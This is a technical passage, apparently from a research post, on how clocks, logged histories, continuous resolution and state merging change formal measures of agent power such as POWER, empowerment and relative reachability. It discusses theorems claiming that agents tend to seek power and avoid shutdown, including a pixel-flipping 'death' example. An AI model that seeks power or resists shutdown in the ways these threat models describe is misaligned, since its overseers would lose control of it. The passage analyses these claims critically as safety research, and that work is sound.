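Suppose each state is a pair $(s,t)$, where $t$ is a clock that starts at zero and advances by one at each step, and the world otherwise works the same way at all times. The agent can then never return to an earlier state. If it leaves a room and walks back in, it is in the same room but in a new state, because $t$ has increased. The older penalty, based on whether the agent can still reach a reference state, therefore reaches its maximum after one step, even if the agent does nothing.

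Comparisons between two states at the same time still work, and the stepwise baseline makes such a comparison because the action and the no-op lead to the same clock reading. At every later time, entering L makes x available, while doing nothing makes y and z available. Entering L therefore loses two of the three final outcomes at each moment, so the relative reachability penalty over final outcomes is still 2/3.

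Over a full list of state-time pairs, however, the penalty depends on when the agent acts. With $n$ ordinary states and a final time $T$, an action at time $t$ that permanently cuts off $m$ states loses about $m(T-t)$ of the $nT$ pairs. The penalty for breaking a vase nine-tenths of the way through an episode is therefore a tenth of the penalty for breaking it at the start. Dividing the number of lost pairs by the number still to come, $n(T-t)$, removes this dependence on timing.

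Adding a clock to the state doesn't change empowerment over $n$ steps. An agent that starts at time $t$ will read $t+n$ on the clock whatever it does, so the reading contains no information about its actions, and $I(A; S', t+n) = I(A; S')$.

### POWER when rewards depend on the time

POWER does change if the modeller draws an independent uniform reward for every pair of state and time. Let $Y_k$ be the reward for being in y at the $k$-th step after arrival, starting from $k=0$. An agent that goes from room R to y stays there for good, so its weighted average reward is

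$$\bar Y = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,Y_k .$$

This has a mean of 1/2. Each $Y_k$ has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of $\bar Y$ is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{12}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2k} = \frac{1-\gamma}{12(1+\gamma)} .$$

The same holds for $\bar Z$, the average reward in z. As with correlated rewards, the expected maximum is the mean plus half the expected gap, and that gap is at most the standard deviation of the difference, so

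$$\text{POWER}(R) = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\lvert \bar Y - \bar Z\rvert \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{6(1+\gamma)}} .$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this bound falls to 1/2, the POWER of room L. The POWER of R is about 0.54 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.51 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Now suppose that a door connects y and z, so that the agent can be in either one at every step. It can then collect the larger of two fresh draws each time, which averages 2/3, and

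$$\text{POWER} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac23$$

for every $\gamma$. This is a case of a theorem that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, prove for what they call time-uniform states. From such a state, all the places the agent could be after a given number of steps have the same next options, or else all of them are permanent. POWER is then the discounted average, over future steps, of the expected maximum of as many draws as there are places within reach at that step.

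Without a clock, the permanent choice and the free choice both score 2/3, because the agent picks the better outcome and stays there. With a clock, an outcome can have a different reward at each moment, so the free choice scores higher than the permanent one. This can reverse a ranking. Without a clock, three permanent outcomes score 3/4 and two connected ones score 2/3. With separate rewards for each moment and $\gamma = 0.9$, the three permanent outcomes score about 0.56 and the two connected ones about 0.67. It would take more than a hundred permanent outcomes to match that score.

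Adding the clock to the state turns each permanent outcome into something like a set of random copies. The agent chooses y once and then receives all of y's later rewards, good and bad. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's goals. The prior assumes that what the agent wants at one moment is unrelated to what it wants at the next. That assumption is poor for someone choosing a house, but better for someone who must choose a single lunch for every day of the coming year. In the lunch case, a low score for the permanent choice is reasonable. If the reward depends only on the place, the prior is a lifted one and the score returns to 2/3.

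A clock that runs forever needs infinitely many states, so modellers usually stop it at a last reading. The agent then collects the reward for that reading forever. If $\gamma$ approaches 1 while the last reading stays fixed, this reward outweighs all the earlier ones, and the POWER of R returns to 2/3. Two modellers who both use a clock and a patient agent can therefore get 1/2 and 2/3 for the same room, so they should report the last reading along with $\gamma$.

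### Adding the history

Adding a small part of the history to the state is enough to make L and R tie. Suppose each room has a green and a red button. In R, green leads to y and red leads to z. In L, both buttons lead to x, so on the original list they count as one option. If the state also records which button the agent pressed to leave the room, x splits into "x by green" and "x by red". The agent can select either, so L now has two options, as R does.

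| | Room L | Room R |
|---|---|---|
| Button not recorded | 0 bits, POWER 1/2 | 1 bit, POWER 2/3 |
| Button recorded | 1 bit, POWER 2/3 | 1 bit, POWER 2/3 |

Recording the whole history in the state can make the measures independent of what the actions do. This happens in any deterministic world where every state has the same number of actions $\lvert A\rvert$ and includes a log of every action so far. Two different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the graph of states is a tree in which every node has $\lvert A\rvert$ branches.

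For empowerment, the sensor reading after $n$ steps now includes the full sequence of actions. There are $\lvert A\rvert^n$ sequences, and the reading identifies each one with certainty, so

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 \lvert A\rvert^n = n\log_2\lvert A\rvert$$

in every state. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, with five actions and two steps, this gives 4.64 bits instead of 3.70. An agent walled into a single cell, which used to have 0 bits, also gets 4.64. Duplicate actions normally add nothing to empowerment, but here they do, because the log gives each of them its own reading. The formula holds even in a noisy world, as long as the log is reliable.

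Any two nodes at the same depth have identical trees below them, so renaming the states can turn one into the other. Renaming doesn't change an IID prior, and Turner and colleagues prove that states related in this way have equal POWER. The common value can also be very high. Suppose the log stops after $k$ more steps and the agent then stays where it is. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, POWER tends to the expected maximum of $\lvert A\rvert^k$ uniform draws. For two steps and five actions, this is 25/26 in both the open cell and the walled cell.

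For relative reachability, any action other than the no-op makes every baseline future unreachable, because all of those histories include a no-op at that step. In a deep tree with five actions, the first such action makes about a fifth of all the states on the list unreachable, whether the agent has broken a vase or stepped to the left. A second makes about 1/25 unreachable, and a third about 1/125. The penalty therefore measures only how early the agent did something.

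### Why a tree alone does not equalise power

These results come from giving every path its own reward or reading. A tree whose branches can end in the same outcome does not produce them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees throughout but takes the final outcomes from a separate list, so several branches can lead to one outcome. Each position gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. In one of Tarsney's definitions, one position is at least as powerful as a second if some renaming of the outcomes turns every lottery available from the second into one available from the first.

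In the building with buttons, room L offers only one lottery, x for certain. Room R offers y for certain, z for certain and any mixture of the two. Renaming x as y puts L's lottery inside R's set, so R is at least as powerful as L, and no renaming puts all of R's lotteries inside L's set. If the modeller lists "x by green" and "x by red" as separate outcomes, renaming works both ways and the rooms are equally powerful. The tree of choices is the same in both cases, and only the outcome labels differ.

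Tarsney also proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, in this sense, as the less powerful one. The proof assumes that every outcome is equally likely to have any given utility. So a modeller who lists the two buttons separately is also claiming that agents are as likely to care about which button they pressed as about where they end up.

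### The unread blog

*MDPs are not subjective* quotes an example from a critic who writes as ofer. In the example, a student can start college right away or take a gap year first, and describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, the graph unrolls into a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, and all the student's choices lead to equal POWER. The critic concludes that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about the state graph unless the reward prior is well chosen.

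Turner agreed with the calculation but pointed out that unrolling the graph and keeping an IID prior changes the assumptions about goals. If the modeller carries the IID prior over from the original states, every reward function ignores the blog and POWER does not change. Drawing a separate reward for every version of the blog instead assumes that the student's goals depend on its exact contents, in which case no choice keeps more goals within reach than any other.

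This does not resolve ofer's complaint, because someone who uses an IID prior by default would make the assumption without noticing. But it shows that the prior needs to be fixed and the blog can stay in the state.

The two also disagreed about whether a log of actions is special. ofer argued that a security camera in the room would have the same effect, since its recording shows what the agent did. Turner replied that once the agent is destroyed, the camera no longer shows its choices, so only one future is possible. The imagined log would keep recording the destroyed agent's "choices", which gives it as many possible futures as a working one. ofer answered that a robot sealed in a box could still be making choices that some part of the world registers, in which case the box matters only if somebody's goals depend on what happens inside it.

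### Goals about whole histories

Turner worked out how much the difference between these two kinds of record matters. In the main example, an agent sees a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects the image. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps full control.

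Suppose the agent's utility can be any function of the sequence of images. Dying leaves one possible sequence, while flipping the second pixel leaves 49 more choices among 10,000 pixels, or $10^{196}$ sequences. The utility of the sequence that follows death can be swapped with that of any one of these. By the same counting argument as for Pac-Man, at least $10^{196}$ rearrangements of any utility function make survival at least as good as death for every one that makes death better.

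If utility depends on the agent's actions as well as the images, both first moves lead to $10^{196}$ histories. The dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step, although nothing happens, and each sequence of choices counts as a different history. The two sets of histories can be swapped one for one, so exactly as many rearrangements strictly favour dying as strictly favour surviving. Turner concludes that an agent with a random utility function of this kind would tend to look as if it were twitching at random.

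The difference comes entirely from what happens after the agent dies. While the agent is alive, each new image already shows which pixel it flipped, so recording the action adds nothing. After death the images no longer depend on the actions, so recording the actions turns one history into $10^{196}$. A designer could get the same effect without recording actions separately, by displaying the agent's last choice in a corner of the next image.

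A smaller version, with a two-by-two image and the same 50 steps, allows a comparison with ordinary state-based rewards. Here the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward per step, which depends only on the last image and whether the agent is alive.

| What utility depends on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Rearrangements that favour survival or are indifferent |
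|---|---|---|---|
| Last image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | At least 8 in 9 |
| All the images | 1 | $4^{49}$, about $3\times10^{29}$ | All but at most one in about $3\times10^{29}$ |
| All the images and actions | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | No tendency either way |

(Turner counts all 16 possible last images in the first row. Each action flips exactly one pixel, however, so after a fixed number of steps only the eight with the right parity can occur.)

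Adding history to the state can strengthen or weaken the case for expecting agents to seek power. In the table, adding the images strengthens it enormously, and then adding the actions removes it. Neither figure is the probability that a real agent would choose to survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls such counts "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

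Thorstad gives an example similar to the log of a dead agent's choices. It starts with a model in which shutdown is a single permanent state, and replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. These states represent harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Accepting this conclusion would mean that agents can easily be made harmless by offering them Dreamland. Someone might reject it because a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same and value them similarly, but they would then have given up counting states as a method.

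The second answer is more convincing, and it also applies to the logged actions. It still allows counting outcomes that goals plausibly distinguish, but then we also need to check whether goals distinguish the outcomes in the surviving branch. Most of the $10^{196}$ image sequences differ in only a few scattered pixels, and an agent that cares only whether the last image shows a face has just two outcomes to choose between.

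### When every action is irreversible

The real world's state graph may be a tree even if the modeller doesn't add a log of past events to the state. If physics is deterministic and reversible, two different pasts can't lead to exactly the same physical state, so a complete enough description of the present also determines the past. A modeller who records the position and velocity of every particle has also recorded the blog, the camera footage and every button press.

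Krakovna raised this as a concern about impact penalties in what she called a chaotic world, where every action is irreversible, including doing nothing, and each branch of the future contains different states. An agent that steps to the left will never reach any of the exact states it would have reached by standing still. A penalty on lost states would then apply to the step just as it applies to breaking a vase.

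Krakovna replies that an agent in such a world can still preserve its options, though not reversibility. Suppose one auxiliary reward function is 1 if the vase is whole at the end and 0 otherwise. The agent can still get 1 after standing still or after stepping to the left, although the step leaves all the air molecules in different places. After breaking the vase, it can get only 0. The AUP penalty is therefore 0 for the step and 1 for the breakage, even though the three branches have no state in common. Random rewards for each exact state would not distinguish the two actions in this way, and if the branches are equally large and varied, the expected penalty is the same for both.

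The reply depends on the choice of reward functions. Krakovna expects chaotic effects to stop being a problem only if designers can find a set that irrelevant details do not dominate. Some rewards that people might care about would still fail, such as an auxiliary reward for the birth of one particular person. Krakovna notes that taking a different route to work can change who is born, so this reward would react to almost anything the agent did. A reward for intact vases works because the agent can protect vases in nearly every branch.

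### A test for keeping a history variable

To decide whether a clock, a log or any other record of the past belongs in the state, a modeller can check whether the outcomes or goals being scored depend on it. This means comparing two situations that differ only in that variable, such as the same student with two different blogs, and asking whether anyone whose goals the score covers would prefer one to the other. A separate comparison shows whether the variable changes what can happen next. If it does, the model must include it for prediction, even when nobody cares about it.

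| Variable | Changes what can happen next | A goal depends on it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of an unread blog | No | No | Leave it out |
| Digits already entered in a lock | Yes | No | Keep it in the state, but not in the rewards or the scored readings |
| Whether a parcel arrived before noon | No | Yes | Keep it in both |
| Whether a borrower has repaid a loan | Yes | Yes | Keep it in both |

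Part of this work may be possible to automate. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, Hutter (2008) describes extracting a state from a long sequence of observations, actions and rewards as an art performed by human designers, and develops a formal criterion as a step towards automating it. Hutter's agents receive rewards, so the data contain information about their goal. A measure of power usually leaves out the reward, so someone who knows the goals has to fill in the third column of the table.

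A goal that depends on the time rarely depends on the exact time. Suppose a patient agent can deliver a parcel at any one of 480 minutes in a working day. If each minute has an independent uniform reward, the agent's POWER is 480/481. If the customer cares only whether the parcel arrives before noon, only two outcomes have separate rewards, and POWER falls to 2/3. The model still needs all 480 minutes to predict when the van will arrive.

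## Setting the resolution in continuous state spaces

Every model so far has had a list of separate states. Positions, speeds and temperatures are continuous, so there is always another value between any two. The measures don't work on continuous states unless the modeller sets a resolution, which is how far apart two states must be before they count as different.

Suppose the storeroom behind room L has a smooth rail one metre long instead of coat pegs, and the agent can hang its key anywhere on it. If the agent's hand shakes even slightly, the probability that the key lands on any given point is zero. Every point then has a reachability of zero from everywhere, so there are no losses for relative reachability to add up. Ji and colleagues run into the same problem with hitting times, the time an agent takes to reach a given state.

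If the hand and the sensor are both exact, empowerment is infinite. When we divide the rail into $n$ equal pieces, choosing a piece transmits $\log_2 n$ bits, and $n$ has no limit. A computer simulation rounds its numbers, so the result is finite, but Salge and colleagues call it meaningless. Each action sequence usually ends in its own reading, so in almost every state empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. Adding a complete log of past actions to the state had the same effect.

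For POWER, an IID prior would give each point on the rail an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent with an exact hand could find a reward arbitrarily close to 1 on even the shortest stretch of rail, so its POWER would be 1. An agent with a shaky hand would get the average of many unrelated rewards, which is 1/2. As the number of copies of a state grows, POWER likewise approaches 1 if the agent can select the copy and 1/2 if the copy is random.

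### Cells and volumes

The simplest remedy is to divide the space into a grid and treat each cell as one state. If the reachable region is $d$-dimensional with volume $V$, cells of width $\varepsilon$ divide it into about $V/\varepsilon^d$ states. Halving the width doubles the count in one dimension and quadruples it in two.

Regions with the same number of dimensions keep their ratio. A floor of 50 square metres has about twice as many cells as a floor of 25, as long as the cells are small compared with both. The ratio does not settle when the dimensions differ. Compare a robot that runs on 100 metres of track with a robot that can drive anywhere on a floor of 25 square metres:

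| Cell width | Cells on the track | Cells on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 25 |
| 25 cm | 400 | 400 |
| 10 cm | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 cm | 10,000 | 250,000 |

When cells are less than 25 centimetres wide, the floor leads, and its lead grows without limit as the cells shrink. A modeller who shrinks the cells for accuracy therefore also favours the floor. Relative reachability has the same problem. If one robot can use both the track and the floor, permanently blocking the track makes 80% of the cells unreachable when they are one metre wide, 29% at ten centimetres and 4% at one centimetre.

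The position of the grid also affects empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 the agent can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes only from where the cells begin. Salge and colleagues also advise against fitting the cells separately to each state, because the scores would no longer be comparable.

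Krakovna and colleagues' similarity function doesn't require dividing the state space into cells, because it gives an agent partial credit for ending up near a target state. The unit of distance sets the resolution instead. But the sum over target states becomes an integral over volume, which for a floor means area. A track has no area, so losing access to it would still count for nothing compared with losing access to the floor.

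### Changing the coordinates

Volumes also depend on the coordinates. Suppose an agent controls a loudspeaker and can play any tone from 100 to 400 hertz in one state, and any tone from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz in another. If frequency is divided into cells of 10 hertz, the agent has 30 tones in the first state and 100 in the second. Frequency can also be measured in octaves, each of which doubles it. The first range spans two octaves and the second spans one, so cells of one semitone, a twelfth of an octave, reverse the ranking by giving the agent 24 tones in the first state and 12 in the second.

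A change of coordinates $y = f(x)$ multiplies the volume of a small region around $x$ by $\lvert\det Df(x)\rvert$, where $Df$ is the matrix of derivatives. A change of units, such as metres to feet, multiplies all volumes of the same dimension by one constant, so it keeps them in the same order of size. Switching from hertz to octaves can change that order because it stretches low frequencies more than high ones.

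In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) avoid infinite empowerment by redefining it, for machines with exact dynamics, as the logarithm of the volume the machine can reach without a collision. They trained a simulated drone on its task reward multiplied by $\log(cV)$, where $V$ is that volume and $c$ is a safety setting. With $c = 0.5$, the drone succeeded on 99% of 100 maps, versus 82% for one trained on the task reward alone.

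The choice of units matters because the method multiplies the log-volume by the task reward. Changing the units adds the same amount to every log-volume, which would have no effect if the drone maximised log-volume alone. If $V$ is an area, switching from metres to feet has the same effect as raising $c$ about elevenfold. Daubt and Redder's drone succeeded on 92% of maps with $c = 1$ and 89% with $c = 10$, so the choice of units makes a modest difference.

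Ratios of densities avoid the problem. Ji and colleagues replace hitting times with a "temporal distance", which compares the time an agent spends at a goal when it starts elsewhere with the time it spends there when it starts at the goal. Both quantities are densities at the same point, so a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Averaging over many goals still requires deciding how much weight to give each region.

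### Smooth rewards for POWER

A grid with an IID prior makes POWER well defined but hardly informative. With uniform rewards and $n$ permanent cells to choose from, POWER is $n/(n+1)$. A state that offers 10 cells scores 0.909, and one that offers 100 scores 0.990. If the modeller divides each cell into a hundred, the scores become 0.9990 and 0.9999. The order stays the same, but every score approaches 1 as the grid gets finer, so a centimetre of rail scores almost as high as a kilometre.

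This prior has no connection between neighbouring points. In finite models a modeller can correlate the rewards of similar outcomes, and the equivalent in a continuum is a random function that changes gradually. One of the simplest is a random wave,

$$r(x) = X\cos\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda} + Y\sin\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal numbers and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The reward at each point has a standard normal distribution, but points much closer together than $\lambda$ have nearly the same reward.

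The POWER of room L is the expected reward at the best point on the rail. The wave's height is $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2}$, which averages $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. A rail of length $D$ covers an angle $\alpha = 2\pi D/\lambda$ of the wave's cycle. If a crest lies on the rail, the agent hangs the key there, and otherwise it uses the end nearer to a crest. Averaging over all positions of the crest gives, for $\alpha$ up to $2\pi$,

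$$\text{POWER}(L) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{\alpha + 2\sin(\alpha/2)}{2\pi}.$$

Refining the grid now makes little difference. At a wavelength of two metres, POWER is 1.022 with ten evenly spaced hooks and 1.026 with either a hundred hooks or the continuous rail. Room R still leads to y or z, and its POWER is 0.56 if their rewards are independent standard normals.

| Wavelength | Room L | Room R |
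|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 m | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| 4 m | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 m | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The rooms tie at a wavelength of about 4.2 metres. With independent rewards, three hooks were enough to put L ahead, however close together the hooks were. With smooth rewards, the result depends on how far the key must move before anyone would care. That distance depends on people's goals, so a modeller can ask other people about it.

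A single wave repeats, so extending the rail beyond one wavelength does not raise the best available reward. Modellers who want distant points to have unrelated rewards can use a Gaussian process, a random function whose correlation between points can fall with distance $d$, for example as $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. The length scale $\ell$ then sets how quickly rewards vary, as the wavelength did, and the expected best reward keeps rising slowly as the region grows. Both the wave and the Gaussian process depend on a distance, so the choice of coordinates still matters. For pitches, a length scale of 100 hertz gives a different prior from a length scale of one semitone, because a semitone spans more hertz at higher pitches.

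Smooth auxiliary reward functions help the AUP penalty in the same way. Suppose an action permanently leaves the key one centimetre from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If the two positions have independent standard normal rewards, the average gap between those rewards is 1.13, however close the positions are. If the reward instead varies across space as a random wave with a wavelength of two metres, the average gap is 0.025.

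Ji and colleagues correct for this differently, by making rewards more variable in smaller states. A state that makes up a share $b$ of the whole has a reward with variance $1/b$. Splitting a state with a share of 1/2 into two equal halves raises the variance from 2 to 4 for each half. An agent that spends equal time in both halves then gets an average reward with variance 2, the same as before the split. This prevents random copies from diluting the score, but it makes selectable copies more of a problem, because choosing the better half is worth 1.13 on average, twice what it would be with variances of 1. As the grid gets finer, this advantage grows without limit unless something restricts how precisely the agent can choose.

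### Noise as the resolution of empowerment

Empowerment gets its resolution from noise. The mutual information compares the probability density of a reading after a known action with its density overall:

$$I(A;S') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(S' \mid A)}{p(S')}\right].$$

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Switching from hertz to octaves therefore leaves empowerment unchanged if the modeller also converts the noise. An error of 10 hertz is about 1.7 semitones at 100 hertz but less than a tenth of a semitone at 2,000 hertz. A modeller who instead adds an error of one semitone at every frequency describes a different sensor, and the ranking of the two states can reverse, as it did with cells.

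When the noise is Gaussian and the actions are small enough for their effects to be roughly linear, empowerment has a simple formula. Suppose the agent can push the system in several independent directions. A push in direction $i$ reaches the sensor multiplied by a gain $g_i$, and the sensor adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The pushes have a limited total power, meaning their average squared size, which is 1 in this example. Writing $P_i$ for the power in direction $i$,

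$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i = 1}\; \sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 P_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

(Salge and colleagues print the formula without the square on the gain. It is needed when the gains are the singular values of the matrix that turns actions into readings, because multiplying a push by $g$ multiplies its power by $g^2$.)

A procedure called water-filling finds the best way to divide the power. It treats the directions as steps on the floor of a tank, each at height $\sigma^2/g_i^2$, so weaker directions have higher steps. The total power is one unit of water poured into the tank. The depth of water above each step is the power for that direction, and a step that stays dry gets none. With gains of 3 and 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the steps are at heights 0.11 and 1, and 94% of the power goes to the stronger direction. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the steps are at heights 0.001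 and 0.01, and the two directions get almost equal shares.

Now compare two states. State a has one direction with a gain of 10, and state b has two directions with a gain of 2 each. In state a all the power goes into the single direction, and in state b each direction gets half, so

$$\mathfrak{E}(a) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{100}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathfrak{E}(b) = \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

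| Noise $\sigma$ | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.97 bits | 14.29 bits |
| 0.1 | 6.64 bits | 7.65 bits |
| 0.204 | 5.61 bits | 5.61 bits |
| 1 | 3.33 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 0.50 bits | 0.03 bits |

The two states tie at $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{24}$. When the noise is small, dividing it by ten adds about 3.3 bits per direction, so the state with more directions ranks higher, just as the floor ranks above the track on a fine grid. When the noise is large, the state with the strongest single direction ranks higher.

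Changing the power can also reverse a ranking, because the formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise. A hundred times more power has the same effect as ten times less noise. Salge and colleagues found such reversals in a simulated pendulum with a motor. With a weak motor, hanging straight down had low empowerment, and a pendulum controlled to increase its empowerment swung upright. With a stronger motor, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there.

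The resolution of empowerment is separate from the length scale of rewards. Ji and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small region can contain any number of distinguishable results, while a reward that changes gradually is almost the same for all of them. For example, an agent that can stop exactly at any of 1,024 points within a centimetre of a mark has 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, it differs by at most 0.02 between any two of these points.

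### How researchers set the noise

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) was an early attempt to compute empowerment without dividing the state space into a grid. It allows continuous states but keeps a finite list of action sequences. Each sequence leads to a Gaussian distribution of results, and the method draws random samples from each distribution to estimate how much the distributions overlap. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then finds the best mix of sequences. In simulation and without any reward, agents that followed the resulting scores swung up and balanced a pendulum, kept a bicycle upright and performed a handstand on a bar.

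The simulated dynamics were exact, so Jung and colleagues added the noise themselves. Too little noise leaves the clouds separate and gives nearly every state the maximum score, while too much hides the differences between actions. They reported knowing no better way to choose the amount than trial and error. For the pendulum they used a variance of 0.01 for both the angle and the angular speed, giving standard deviations of 0.1 radians (almost six degrees) and 0.1 radians per second. For the bicycle the variance was 0.001. Using the same number for an angle and a speed makes their relative precision depend on the unit of time.

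Sampling was slow, so later researchers looked for formulas. Salge and colleagues approximated the effect of small actions by a matrix and applied water-filling to its gains. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, modelled the dynamics with neural networks that output Gaussian distributions, which also allowed continuous actions. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) used water-filling for linear systems that an agent observes through an imperfect sensor.

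Where the noise enters also matters. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, observe that the system amplifies disturbances to the motion along with the actions, because both pass through the same dynamics. Suppose that in one dimension these disturbances, with variance $W$, are the only noise. If the gain is $g$, a push of power $P$ arrives with power $g^2P$ and the disturbance with variance $g^2W$. The gain cancels in their ratio, so every state with a nonzero gain has the same empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore consider noise in the final observation essential for comparing states, and they note that it sets the resolution. The size of the time step mattered much less, since the pendulum's highest empowerment converged as they repeatedly shortened the step.

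Recent work states these choices more openly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* specifies a sensor, its noise and a power limit for each agent, and treats the influence of other agents as additional noise. When its 125 simulated agents each maximised their own empowerment, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach flocked together. The paper concludes that the choice of sensor matters, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

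*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a little noise "to ensure finite channel capacity", then scores states by half the logarithm of the determinant of the final state's covariance matrix. The full capacity formula also subtracts the same expression for the noise alone. If the noise is the same in every state, omitting that term shifts every score equally, so the ranking stays correct. But the score is no longer a capacity, since it can be negative and changes with the units. If the noise varies from state to state, as it would after a conversion from hertz to octaves, omitting the term can also change the ranking.

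### The entropy of future paths

Other measures of freedom of action use the entropy of an agent's possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed one in 2013, called causal entropic forcing. As Tiomkin and colleagues describe it, the agent chooses actions that maximise the entropy of the system's future trajectories. For continuous paths, entropy requires a reference measure $m$, which specifies how much volume each set of paths has:

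$$h = -\int p \,\log_2 \frac{p}{m}.$$

Suppose a loudspeaker path consists of ten tones, each drawn independently and uniformly in hertz from the available range. If the reference measure is uniform in hertz, the high range scores about 17 bits higher than the low range. If it is uniform in octaves, the low range scores about 9 bits higher. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the reference measure.

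Path entropy also counts variation that the agent does not control. Tiomkin and colleagues define a "kicked" version that measures only how much the agent's first action affects the later path. Because this version is a mutual information, the reference measure cancels, and the modeller has to specify the noise instead.

### Reporting a range of resolutions

Anyone who publishes a power score for a continuous system should compute it over a range of resolutions and report where the ranking changes. For the Gaussian example, a sufficient report would be that state b has more empowerment than state a when the noise is below 0.20, and less when it is above, at a total power of 1. What the modeller should vary depends on the measure:

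| Measure | What sets the resolution |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Cell width, or the unit of distance in the similarity function |
| POWER and the AUP penalty | Length scale of the rewards |
| Empowerment | Sensor noise relative to the power of the actions |
| Path entropy | Reference measure, together with any cell width |

The range should run from the finest difference the sensor can register, or anyone might care about, to the coarsest plausible one. If engineers know that a sensor's error lies between 0.05 and 0.1, state b ranks first across that whole range, so they don't need the exact figure. If they know only that the error lies between 0.1 and 0.5, they can't determine the ranking until someone measures the error.

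Settings that exist only for the computation, such as the grid spacing and time step, need a different check. Once the noise or length scale is fixed, the score should eventually stop changing as the grid gets finer or the time step gets shorter, and shifting the grid should not affect it. If the score keeps changing as the grid gets finer, the cell width is still setting the resolution.

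## Merging states that behave alike

Extra copies, clocks and finer grids all add states. Computer scientists have a standard procedure that reduces the number of states by merging those that behave alike, and a modeller can run it before computing a score. It can remove both the coat pegs and the random lamps from the building's list of states, but only if the modeller first specifies which outcomes count as different.

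### The bisimulation test

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the definition that Givan, Dean and Greig chose after comparing several. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G \mid s,a) = P(G \mid t,a).$$

The second condition concerns groups of states, so two states can pass the test even if they never lead to the same individual state. In a rewardless MDP, labels take the place of rewards. Each state has a label, such as "storeroom", and states in the same group must have the same label.

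A method called partition refinement finds the groups. It starts with one group for each label. In each round it compares the states within each group and separates any two that have different probabilities of moving into some current group. It stops when a round separates nothing. The result is the coarsest valid grouping, because the method separates only states that every valid grouping must keep apart. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that works from any starting partition, including one group per label. The running time grows at most in proportion to $\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^3$.

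Suppose the storeroom behind room L has two coat pegs, and a lamp visible to the agent everywhere goes on or off at random at each step. There are seven places (the hallway, L, R, the two pegs, y and z) and two lamp settings, which makes 14 states. The agent always has a green and a red button. In the hallway, green leads to L and red leads to R. In L, each button leads to a different peg. In R, green leads to y and red leads to z. At the pegs, y and z, the buttons do nothing. The modeller uses four labels: "storeroom", "y", "z" and "on the way".

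| Round | Groups, with the number of states in each |
|---|---|
| Start | Storeroom (4), y (2), z (2), on the way (6) |
| After round 1 | Storeroom (4), y (2), z (2), hallway (2), L (2), R (2) |
| After round 2 | No change |

In the first round, the states on the way separate because L leads to the storeroom, R leads to y or z, and the hallway leads to neither. The second round separates nothing more, and the six remaining groups are the six states of the original building.

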